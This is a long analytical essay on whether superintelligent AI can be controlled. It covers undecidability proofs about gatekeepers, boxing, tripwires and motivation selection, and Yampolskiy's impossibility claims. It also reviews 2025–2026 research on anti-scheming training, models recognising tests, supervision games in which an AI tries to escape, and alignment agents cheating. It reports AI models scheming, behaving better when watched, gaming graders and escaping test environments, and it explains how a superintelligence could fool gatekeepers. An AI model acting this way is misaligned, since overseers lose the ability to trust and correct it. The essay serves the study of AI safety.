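The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. To certify it on good evidence, a gatekeeper would have to solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for almost three centuries. Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million steps, enough to check every even number up to 2,000,004, and it looked safe throughout. A similar program, which opens the safe if it finds a square that isn't below one million, opened it at step 1,001.

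The Goldbach program also shows a limit to CSER's reply. Choosing a particular program doesn't guarantee that people can check it. This one is only a few lines long and everyone can read it, yet nobody knows whether it is safe. But a bank could still decline to run it until someone settled the question.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes a similar point about the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face. It argues that no method can certify that a program has no exploitable flaw from the cases the method has examined, whereas one working attack is enough to refute the claim.

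Pérez-Acle considers two rules that are even harder to check. One is that a program's public report must never depend on a secret, and the other is that every customer must eventually get an answer. No rulebook can confirm every violation of these rules either. A customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow, so the wait alone can't prove that the second rule has been broken.

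### Time limits

Suppose that every program may run for at most T steps. The gatekeeper can then test whether a program opens the safe in that time by running it for T steps in a sandbox, where it can't open the real safe. The question is therefore decidable, but answering it takes as long as running the program. *Free Agency and Determinism* recounts an earlier, similar argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd that predicting every decision is impossible in general but possible when there is a deadline, though it takes computing time.

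Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can do much better in the worst case. His proof uses a program, adapted from Contrary, that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code. The program then opens the safe if the gatekeeper permits it and does nothing if the gatekeeper forbids it. If a gatekeeper reaches its verdict well before the time limit, the program has enough time left to make that verdict wrong.

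He tried this on eight simple gatekeepers. For each one, he wrote a self-referential program and used eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time limit was always right. The other seven, including one that tossed a coin and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were always wrong. Another of the seven ran the program for half the time limit. With a limit of 1,024 steps, it gave its verdict after 513 steps, and the program opened the safe at step 515.

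As a program's memory grows, a gatekeeper that is always correct soon needs too much computation to be practical. A program with m bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ different states, and the gatekeeper may need about that many steps. With 200 bits, enough to store 25 letters, that is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second about 5 × 10³⁴ years.

Most programs are not like this. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and tested how often a short trial run would miss the unsafe ones. Among the longest programs, a trial of 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, one of 16 steps missed 2.9 per cent and one of 32 steps missed 0.2 per cent. Across the whole collection, trials of 64 steps missed only two unsafe programs, and trials of 128 steps missed none.

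For the rule about secrets, between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the innocent programs failed the test however long it lasted. These programs published the same endless sequence whatever the secret was, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so the two reports never matched when the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about accidents in short programs, though he doesn't claim that his random programs resemble real AI systems. But a superintelligence trying to get past its gatekeeper could search for exactly the programs that the gatekeeper gets wrong. To use his construction, it would have to be able to run the gatekeeper's code or a copy of it. Developers could try to keep the code secret, but it would be risky to rely on a superintelligence never discovering it.

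### A gatekeeper that can refuse

The self-referential programs defeat a gatekeeper only because it has to be right about every program, including the safe ones. A bank guard, by contrast, can keep out any visitor whose honesty he can't determine, and keeping out an honest visitor doesn't make the bank less secure.

Pérez-Acle shows that the same approach works for programs. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no unsafe program, and it can turn away the rest. Linux uses such a gatekeeper for small programs that extend the core of the operating system, and it rejects any it can't prove safe. In another experiment, Pérez-Acle applied cautious methods to all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in his test language. The methods certified 98.2 per cent for safety and made no mistakes. Longer programs would be harder, and he proves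 that any such gatekeeper will turn away infinitely many safe programs.

Refusal also deals with a worry that Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the 2021 proof, raised in the press release. He said that people might not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped in order to contain the AI. People could refuse to run any program that the algorithm had not cleared within an hour. This would exclude some safe programs, but they would not have to wait indefinitely.

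Another option is to block the dangerous action instead of predicting it. HaltHarm first runs T cut off from the world, where Alfonseca and colleagues assume it is harmless whatever it computes. The danger comes only when HaltHarm moves on to HarmHumans, so a monitor that blocked this operation would prevent the harm without knowing whether T stops. But real harmful actions aren't labelled, and a monitor would have to tell whether an email is an ordinary request to a supplier or the first step of a fraud. Pérez-Acle likewise says that his forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm.

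Alfonseca and colleagues also allow for imperfect containment. They write that people have made progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that the best case for containment is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That is a large concession for a paper with their title, because an arbitrarily small risk could be low enough to accept. They could have conceded more in one respect, since a gatekeeper that refuses whenever it is unsure can make all its errors on the side of caution. But an error rate measured in ordinary tests would mean little if the machine were searching for the cases the gatekeeper gets wrong.

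The proofs rule out a single perfect checker for all programs. They leave open whether people could build a particular superintelligence and prove that it is safe, or could reduce the chance of failure to an acceptable level without the proof that Yampolskiy demands. A proof would require an exact definition of harm and a system simple enough for people or their tools to reason about, and a neural network with billions of learned numbers is a very poor candidate. Turing's theorem doesn't show that this difficulty is insurmountable, though it may be.

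## From "no known method" to "no control"

The theorems about perfect checkers don't settle whether people could control one particular superintelligence, so anyone who thinks control is impossible needs another argument. Many point to the record of failure. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examined eight methods of constraint and found serious problems with all of them. Harris claims about as much in the fourth premise, which is only that nobody knows an adequate method. Yampolskiy goes much further and concludes that no such method exists.

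### Limiting what the machine can do

Four of Bostrom's methods are forms of capability control. One of them, boxing, cuts the machine off from the world. Its makers might keep it off the internet, give it no robot arms and let it communicate only through a screen. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) quotes two escapes that Bostrom imagined. The machine might send radio signals by moving electrons around its own circuits, or it might talk a guard into letting it out. Metal shielding would probably block the radio signals. The guard is a bigger problem, because people built the machine to get answers and somebody has to read them.

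Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, calls this kind of constraint external because it governs the relations between the machine and people. An internal constraint governs the machine's own make-up, including its abilities and values. The distinction doesn't quite match Bostrom's, because a machine deliberately given a poor memory is under an internal constraint that limits what it can do, not what it tries to do.

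*The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk by Chalmers, lists his conditions for a very strict box. People should create the AI in a simulated world, let nothing in from outside, go slowly and allow no "red pills" (in *The Matrix*, a red pill shows the hero that his world is a simulation). But Yampolskiy quotes Chalmers as saying that a perfectly leakproof world "is impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless because people couldn't learn anything from the AI if no information got out.

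Some outputs leak less information than others, though. A machine that may answer only yes or no sends one bit per question, so a thousand answers contain about as much information as 125 characters of text. That leaves very little room for persuasion, but the answers could still tell chemists which of a thousand compounds to test first. The machine could also lie, and the chemists might then spend years on whichever compounds suited it.

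Incentive methods leave the machine free to act but make cooperating serve its goals. Societies handle most people this way. A cashier who would like to empty the till also wants to keep her job and stay out of prison. The arrangement works because the cashier is weaker than the police. A superintelligence that could seize whatever it was working for would no longer need its employers.

Stunting limits a machine's abilities, for instance by giving it slow hardware or little data. A heavily stunted machine is safe because it isn't superintelligent, but nobody knows how much stunting would leave a machine both useful and harmless. Bostrom warned that an intelligent enough machine might infer a lot from very little data.

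Tripwires are automatic tests that shut the machine down if they detect something alarming, such as an attempt to reach the internet or a sudden jump in ability. They catch only what somebody thought to test for, and a machine that knew about them could avoid setting them off. A shutdown also doesn't fix the cause, and the makers may be tempted to adjust a few settings and switch the machine on again.

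Methods of control can be combined. If a box, a tripwire and a set of incentives each failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. The failures probably wouldn't be independent against a superintelligence, because a machine that could talk its way past a guard might well spot the tripwire too. If one machine in twenty could defeat every layer, the risk of failure would never fall below 5 per cent, however many layers the makers added. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure. It could still be valuable if it lasted long enough for people to find out what the machine was trying to do.

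### Shaping what it tries to do

A machine whose goals match its makers' goals has no reason to escape from them, so Bostrom put more hope in motivation selection. The obvious approach is direct specification, in which the makers write down the goal or the rules. Agar repeats Bostrom's examples of how this can go wrong. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. A longer rule would exclude those two results, but it would still be open to interpretation, just as judges still have to decide what laws mean after centuries of legislators making them more detailed.

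Domesticity gives the machine modest aims, such as answering questions while affecting everything else as little as possible. "As little as possible" is hard to measure. A correct answer about how to eradicate malaria would change hundreds of millions of lives, and people would ask the question because they want that effect. Even with a modest aim, the machine could also take drastic steps if it decides that it needs ten more data centres to be sure of its answer.

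With indirect normativity, the makers tell the machine how to discover the right values instead of listing them. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's proposal that the machine act on what an improved humanity would wish. The makers don't have to write down everything people care about, but they still have to describe the method correctly, and they may be unable to tell whether the machine has applied it well.

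The evidence about what people value is ambiguous too. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that one of two chess players usually loses, "but not on purpose". An observer who assumed that people always get what they want would conclude that the loser was trying to lose. To learn values from behaviour, a machine has to identify mistakes, and it can't do that from the behaviour alone.

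Augmentation starts with a mind that already has decent motives, perhaps a human brain or a software copy of one, and makes it more intelligent. The motives might not survive the process, just as some decent people change when they become powerful. The method is also of little use to a company whose AI wasn't developed from a human brain.

Evolution has done something like motivation selection, with mixed results. Yampolskiy mentions that babies get far more intelligent creatures to look after them, which happens because most parents strongly want to. Evolution also made sex pleasant, and sex used to lead fairly reliably to children, but Agar points out that people were clever enough to invent contraception and keep the pleasure. Yampolskiy adds that babies aren't in charge, however well their parents treat them. He is right, so the example of babies shows that someone can be safe with a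 superior intelligence, but not that they can control it.

Agar thinks Bostrom's way of testing these methods guaranteed that they would fail. Bostrom imagined himself as the superintelligence and looked for a way around each method, and anyone who can assume almost unlimited intelligence will generally find one. If Bostrom's reasoning were sound, Agar says, delay would achieve nothing and people would have to abandon AI altogether.

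The reasoning seems sound for a box or a tripwire, where the machine may be an opponent. It is much less convincing for motivation selection, because a machine that already had the right motives wouldn't be looking for a way around them. The danger there is that the makers get the motives wrong, which they could do without being outwitted.

### Who has to prove what

Without relying on Bostrom's list, Yampolskiy argues that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, that partial safety isn't enough when extinction is at stake, and that there may be only one attempt. He concludes that the burden of proof is on those who think control is possible. According to *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of his 2024 book, he believes nobody should develop the technology without such a proof.

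Nobody has shown that the problem is solvable, but what follows from this depends on what people propose to do. Yampolskiy says computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they spend money on it. As a rule for research, this is too strict, especially since he would ideally like a constructive proof, one that shows how to build the solution. Nobody can supply such a proof before starting to look for it.

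The step from "no known method" to "no control" makes much more sense as a rule for deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe before selling it, and can't just point out that nobody has proved the drug poisonous. But the company shows this through trials, and doesn't need a mathematical proof.

People also rely on unproved security every day. Much of the encryption that protects online banking depends on certain calculations being too slow to carry out, which no mathematician has proved. Yampolskiy answers this well in *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He says that the victim of a hack gets a new password and credit card and moves on, whereas nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

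Yampolskiy's premise about partial safety is harder to reconcile with his other claims. He also says that people can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts" and that this is a lot better than doing nothing. If so, partial safety is worth having. He can still demand a method that leaves very little risk, but that demand is no reason to think no such method exists.

Even if the burden of proof does fall on the optimists, their failure to meet it would only leave the question open. Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that no safe design exists, not just that people may fail to find one. He has to prove that claim, and some of his arguments for it are weak. One is that safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible minds, so the chance of hitting on one by luck is infinitely small. But designers don't choose at random. Car makers build cars that drive, even though nearly every possible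 arrangement of car parts doesn't.

Another argument is that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be equally intelligent. That may be true, but people could still foresee the result of its work, provided they knew its goal, just as a beginner who can't predict any of a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win.

### Two senses of "impossible"

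In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) noticed that people use "impossible" in two ways. Sometimes they mean that they have a mathematical proof, given certain axioms, and sometimes they mean, "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that his own uses had all been of the second kind. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, makes a similar point with an example from physics. The laws of thermodynamics are a strong guarantee that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, but having no idea how to build something doesn't guarantee that it can't be built.

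In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky also pointed out that an impossibility claim applies to every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. He mentioned that humans are minds too, and that some of them are nice. Nice humans show that intelligence and goodwill can go together, but they don't refute the claim because they aren't superintelligent.

Yudkowsky was still not an optimist. He said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of solving the problem if people had 200 years and no penalty for failure. They may have neither, so they might not find a solution in time even if one exists.

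Yampolskiy replies that he means "impossible" in the mathematical sense. He says that optimists offer opinions, while multiple impossibility results support his view. The results are real, but a method that controlled one design with a very small risk would not contradict any of the ones about computation. Yampolskiy himself quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who says that if no method of a certain kind can solve a problem, we should look carefully at methods of other kinds.

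The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argues that early failures are weak evidence that a problem is very difficult, let alone impossible. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely researchers were to have found a solution by now, if one existed. Suppose someone initially gives a problem a 50 per cent chance of having a solution. If researchers had only a 20 per cent chance of finding it by now, their failure lowers that estimate to about 44 per cent. If they had a 90 per cent chance, it lowers the estimate to about 9 per cent.

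Christiano added that researchers can usually solve a clean problem about algorithms, or prove that it has no solution, within ten years. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and by late 2026 they had done neither for the control problem. By his rule, the control problem probably isn't clean. Christiano allowed for this and expected a messy problem to be mostly a long list of relatively easy tasks. That would be encouraging, but the tasks could also be hard.

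The forecasts that Yampolskiy collected vary widely. Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, put the chance of successful alignment in a narrow sense at about 80 per cent. Another researcher, making a snap judgement, gave humanity about a 1 per cent chance of solving a version of the problem within 20 years.

### One attempt or many

Agar accepts that nobody has a solution yet but thinks people should proceed on the assumption that they will find one. He compares the problem to making a better car battery. The best electric car of 2015, a Tesla, could go 435 kilometres on one charge. Even if nobody could yet make a battery good for 600, it was reasonable to expect one, because designers only had to continue the same kind of work. By contrast, it would be unreasonable to start building cages for a live Tyrannosaurus on the assumption that somebody will soon invent time travel.

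Agar was right about batteries. The Lucid Air, which went on sale in 2021, had an official American range of more than 800 kilometres. But anyone could measure the range of electric cars and see it rising. There is no comparable measure of progress towards controlling a superintelligence, and a company can make its models more capable without getting better at controlling them.

Agar mainly argues that machines will become capable agents gradually. Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar calls such a machine a clumsy agent. If a clumsy machine meant for cancer research formed the goal of giving people cancer, it might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and somebody would notice. Its makers could then correct it and try again, much as parents correct a child,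 but they could also rewrite its program. By the time machines were skilled agents, they would be well behaved and would help to restrain any that weren't.

Yampolskiy accepts part of this. He grants that people get several attempts at the easier control problems, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he says that they can "definitely keep up for a while". He thinks they get only one attempt at the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself. He and Agar could therefore agree that many easier attempts will come before the single hardest one, and that what matters is how much people learn from them.

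Programmers might learn too little from a clumsy machine. Agar imagines them rewriting the offending lines of code, but a neural network consists of billions of learned numbers, with no line that specifies its goal. Correcting the machine could also teach it to behave well only when somebody is watching. Bostrom called the possible result a treacherous turn. A machine cooperates while it is weak, because that is its best policy, and might look exactly like a friendly one until it is strong enough to win and stops cooperating.

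Gradual progress helps because a machine that tries to deceive everyone and gets caught will probably come before one that succeeds, and that would be a very useful warning. Developers got a related warning from the models that broke out of their test environments in 2026, but only after those models had hacked into real companies.

Agar also claims that any delay to AI would delay the solution. This is true only if control research can't advance without more capable AI. If researchers can still learn a lot from existing models, a pause would give them time to do so. He compares the remaining danger to that of a morning jog, which briefly raises the risk of a heart attack but is still worth it for most people, though a jogger risks only her own life.

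### A perpetual safety machine

Even if the first superintelligence behaved well, it would have to keep behaving well, and Yampolskiy thinks this is impossible too. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compares the control problem to building a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with perpetual motion. In another 2024 remark, quoted in *Designing for perpetual control*, he explains that the system would keep learning and rewriting its code, and that every new version would have to be as safe as the one before.

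Perpetual motion is impossible because a machine can't keep doing work without a supply of energy. No known law of nature rules out lasting safety, and people could keep supplying effort from outside, just as a fridge keeps milk cold for as long as someone powers and repairs it. The remaining argument is that anything that can fail will eventually fail. That is true if the yearly chance of failure stays the same, but needn't be if it falls. The table gives the probability of avoiding failure over various periods.

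| Yearly chance of failure | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1%, then half as much each year | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 97% | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 0.01%, then twice as much each year | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A machine has some chance of lasting for ever if its yearly risks of failure add up to a finite total and none of them is 100 per cent. For example, if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent, so the machine has about a 98 per cent chance of never failing. If the risk instead falls from 1 per cent to a half, a third, a quarter of 1 per cent and so on, the total grows without limit and the machine is certain to fail eventually. This has no practical importance, though, because the chance of failure would take about 7 × 10²⁹ years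 to reach 50 per cent.

The doubling risk is much more worrying. It starts at a hundredth of the constant risk, and both give a 90 per cent chance of getting through the first ten years, but the doubling risk makes failure certain by the fifteenth year. A decade without a disaster would be poor evidence of which risk people faced.

The risk from a machine that keeps changing depends on how often it changes and how dangerous each change is. If it changes 1,000 times a year and each change has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining its alignment, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. If the number of changes doubles the next year, each one has to be four times safer for the yearly risk to halve. Yampolskiy doesn't expect changes to become safer like this, because he thinks that every safety patch introduces new weaknesses. He quotes Yudkowsky, who thought that an AI should in principle be able to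 improve itself and reliably keep its original preferences, though this would be difficult in practice.

Nobody has measured these rates, but they probably depend heavily on the machine's own aims. A superintelligence with the right aims would have a reason to check each new version of itself, because a version with different aims wouldn't pursue the present ones. It would also get better at checking as it became more capable, so the risk could fall quickly. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would have the same reason to preserve them, and only the box and the tripwires would constrain it. These would become less effective as it improved, so the risk would rise. Hackers and hostile governments would add some risk in either case. Constant change therefore doesn't make failure inevitable, but people would have to get the machine's motives right before it outgrew their other constraints.

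### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found that values account for little of the disagreement between people who fear superintelligence and those who don't. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast and to compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. On existential risk, the danger that AI will destroy humanity, they had 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. For each pair that clashed, they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. On average, 40.1 per cent of these were about what causes what, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about present facts and 11.1 per cent about values.

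One example is the disagreement between Yampolskiy and LeCun. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether a large population of good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. LeCun points out that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, but Yampolskiy thinks this history is no guide to a failure that nobody survives.

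The percentages describe what podcast guests said, not who was right, and the same 193 conclusions appear in thousands of pairs. Language models also did the classifying. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover the comparisons between speakers.

Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to narrow disagreements about forecasts, and research and critical tests to narrow disagreements about causes. This is plausible for the pace of AI progress, which people can observe as it happens, but less so for whether humanity could recover from losing control of a superintelligence, because the only direct test would be to lose control of one.

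## What present methods achieve

Developers can't test a method of control on a superintelligence before one exists, but they constantly test methods on current models. Results from 2025 and 2026 show that training can make many kinds of bad behaviour much rarer. It is harder to tell whether a model has really changed or has only learned to recognise tests.

### How developers shape a model's behaviour

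A language model first learns to predict text, which teaches it to write threatening letters as well as polite ones. Developers then train it on feedback from people or other models, who compare several answers to the same request. This training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The results depend on how well the judges can evaluate answers, so if they mistake confidence for correctness, the model learns to sound confident.

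Developers also give models written principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, teaches a model to read a set of rules and reason about them before it acts. These models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", which supervisors can read for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that this works only if training does not reward or penalize the reasoning itself, because a model graded on its thoughts may learn to write thoughts that look good. OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models. It saw no clear sign that their reasoning revealed less as a result, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

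Researchers can also look inside the model by training a simple classifier to spot patterns in its internal numbers that tend to accompany, say, a false statement. OpenAI has begun to use classifiers on its models' internal activity, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A classifier doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it may miss a kind of lie that was not in its training examples.

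A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. A railway operator might argue that two trains can't meet on a single track because the signals prevent it, and then produce evidence that the signals work.

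*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the safeguards around it are strong enough, that it can be trusted even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is the easiest to support with tests, but nobody could plausibly claim it for a superintelligence.

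### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train two models not to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals their makers don't share. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, for example by falsely reporting that it has fixed a program.

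Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to apply rules against deception in a narrow set of situations, all involving a temptation to break rules in secret. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations covering other kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test.

| Share of test samples in which the model | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
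|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a covert action | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Mentioned in its reasoning that this might be a test | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about thirty times rarer. Most of the evaluations differed from the training, so the models must have learned something broader than a list of forbidden acts.

The second row of figures makes the first harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they recognise a test. When the researchers removed thoughts about testing from o3's reasoning, it took more covert actions, and when they inserted such thoughts, it took fewer.

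The table gives a rough limit on how much of the fall in covert actions could be due to the models recognising tests. If every sample in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, this would explain at most 4.5 points of a 12.6-point fall. For o4-mini, it would explain at most 5.5 points of an 8.4-point fall. Most of o3's improvement must then have another cause, unless the models often recognised tests without writing it down, which nobody can rule out.

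A more worrying result for the future is that the share of samples mentioning testing rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent while OpenAI trained a model purely to make it more capable, with no safety training. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and never mistakes real use for one. If it recognises a share r of its tests, it misbehaves in real use at 1/(1 − r) times the measured rate. When r is 20.6 per cent, the real rate is about a quarter higher than the measured rate, which is tolerable, but it rises to a hundred times the measured rate when r is 99 per cent.

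Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that models' ability to spot tests might be improving faster than researchers' ability to test them.

The training also worked less well on ordinary conversations, cutting deception from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent on a set modelled on real ChatGPT use. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements use different methods and says it doesn't fully understand why the gain was smaller. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would produce this pattern, but several more ordinary explanations would also fit.

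In another experiment, the researchers gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the same training. The training largely suppressed the goal, though further probing still found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue it. The researchers did not try to make the model resist the training, as a genuine schemer might. They also found that later training in skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, still far below the original 8.7 per cent. Apollo Research concluded that the method as studied is not sufficient for future models.

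Its later work gives more reason for caution. In July 2026 it reported that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. In October it reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes considers how its actions during training will affect its later behaviour. A model would need to think this way before it could protect its goals by behaving well in training, but thinking this way falls far short of carrying out such a plan.

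### Weak supervisors and strong systems

Feedback and testing both need a judge who can tell good work from bad. If people can no longer do this, the judge will have to be an AI they already trust, which will probably be weaker than the system it judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how the chance of successful supervision falls as the capability gap between judge and system widens.

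Researchers had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an adversary. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge hears two models defend opposite answers and must choose the right one. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for hidden sabotage in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while another model narrates what happens.

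They rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess uses. If the guard's rating is G and the adversary's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On that scale, a gap of 400 points means that voters would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

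At that gap, Engels and colleagues estimated that supervision would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. Even the Debate figure is poor, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. These estimates assume the best use of intermediate supervisors, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to supervise a stronger one still.

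A made-up example shows how far this chain can help. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over an adversary of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating. Suppose also that the system to be supervised is 800 points above the first guard in general ability.

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
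|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Each step is more likely to succeed if it is smaller, but one failure breaks the whole chain, so beyond a certain point adding steps lowers the overall chance of success. If the guard had no advantage over an adversary of equal ability, no step could have better than an even chance, and a single step would be best.

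The games differed in whether intelligence helped the guard or the adversary more. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, intelligence helped the adversaries more, mainly because their programs worked more often rather than because they hid the sabotage better. This suggests that developers should look for forms of supervision in which intelligence helps the supervisor more than the adversary, though they should not assume that every task has one.

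The percentages deserve little weight. Engels and colleagues told the models to act as adversaries, which is different from having bad aims, and extrapolated from fitted lines. The Wargames results also partly reflect the kind of story that one model, the narrator, tends to produce. For example, a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, whom the AI tries to manipulate, appeared in 12 per cent of the transcripts.

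### Automated alignment research

AI might also help by finding better training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, power seeking, inventing facts and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong.

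Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write it up before seeing any result and train the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from telling the truth in 40 per cent of cases to 70 per cent has achieved half of the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean of these improvements across the benchmarks. It is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on two benchmarks and ignoring a third.

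The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements also held on a benchmark the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers let an agent optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Much of the success therefore depended on having several good measures of the same failure.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the automated methods, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts. But people can't make 150 attempts in two days, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid people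 $150 an hour.

One experiment came closer to the situation that matters for superintelligence, where a weaker system has to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the model's score on a simulated behaviour audit to 65 per cent, using around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was working on, so the scores don't show that Sonnet had done nearly all of Anthropic's work.

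Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the cheats became a reported method. But the final reviewer was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the figure includes only the cheating that one copy of the model recognised in another.

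### The developers' own judgements

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Several, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned models that had got into real organisations' systems.

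Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the reasoning behind the rating in a form much like a safety case. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remains. Anthropic bases the claim about unnoticed misalignment on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models.

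Several of these lines of evidence could fail for the same reason. If the model could recognise tests, that would undermine the current results, and if earlier models could too, their record would be less reassuring. Anthropic lists this among the limitations, along with the possibility that abilities or inclinations change suddenly as models grow.

A model can get better at staying within its instructions while getting worse at refusing malicious ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 is an example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best results of any model so far on an audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it is much less likely than its recent predecessors to overstep the limits it has been given. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in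 the comparison.

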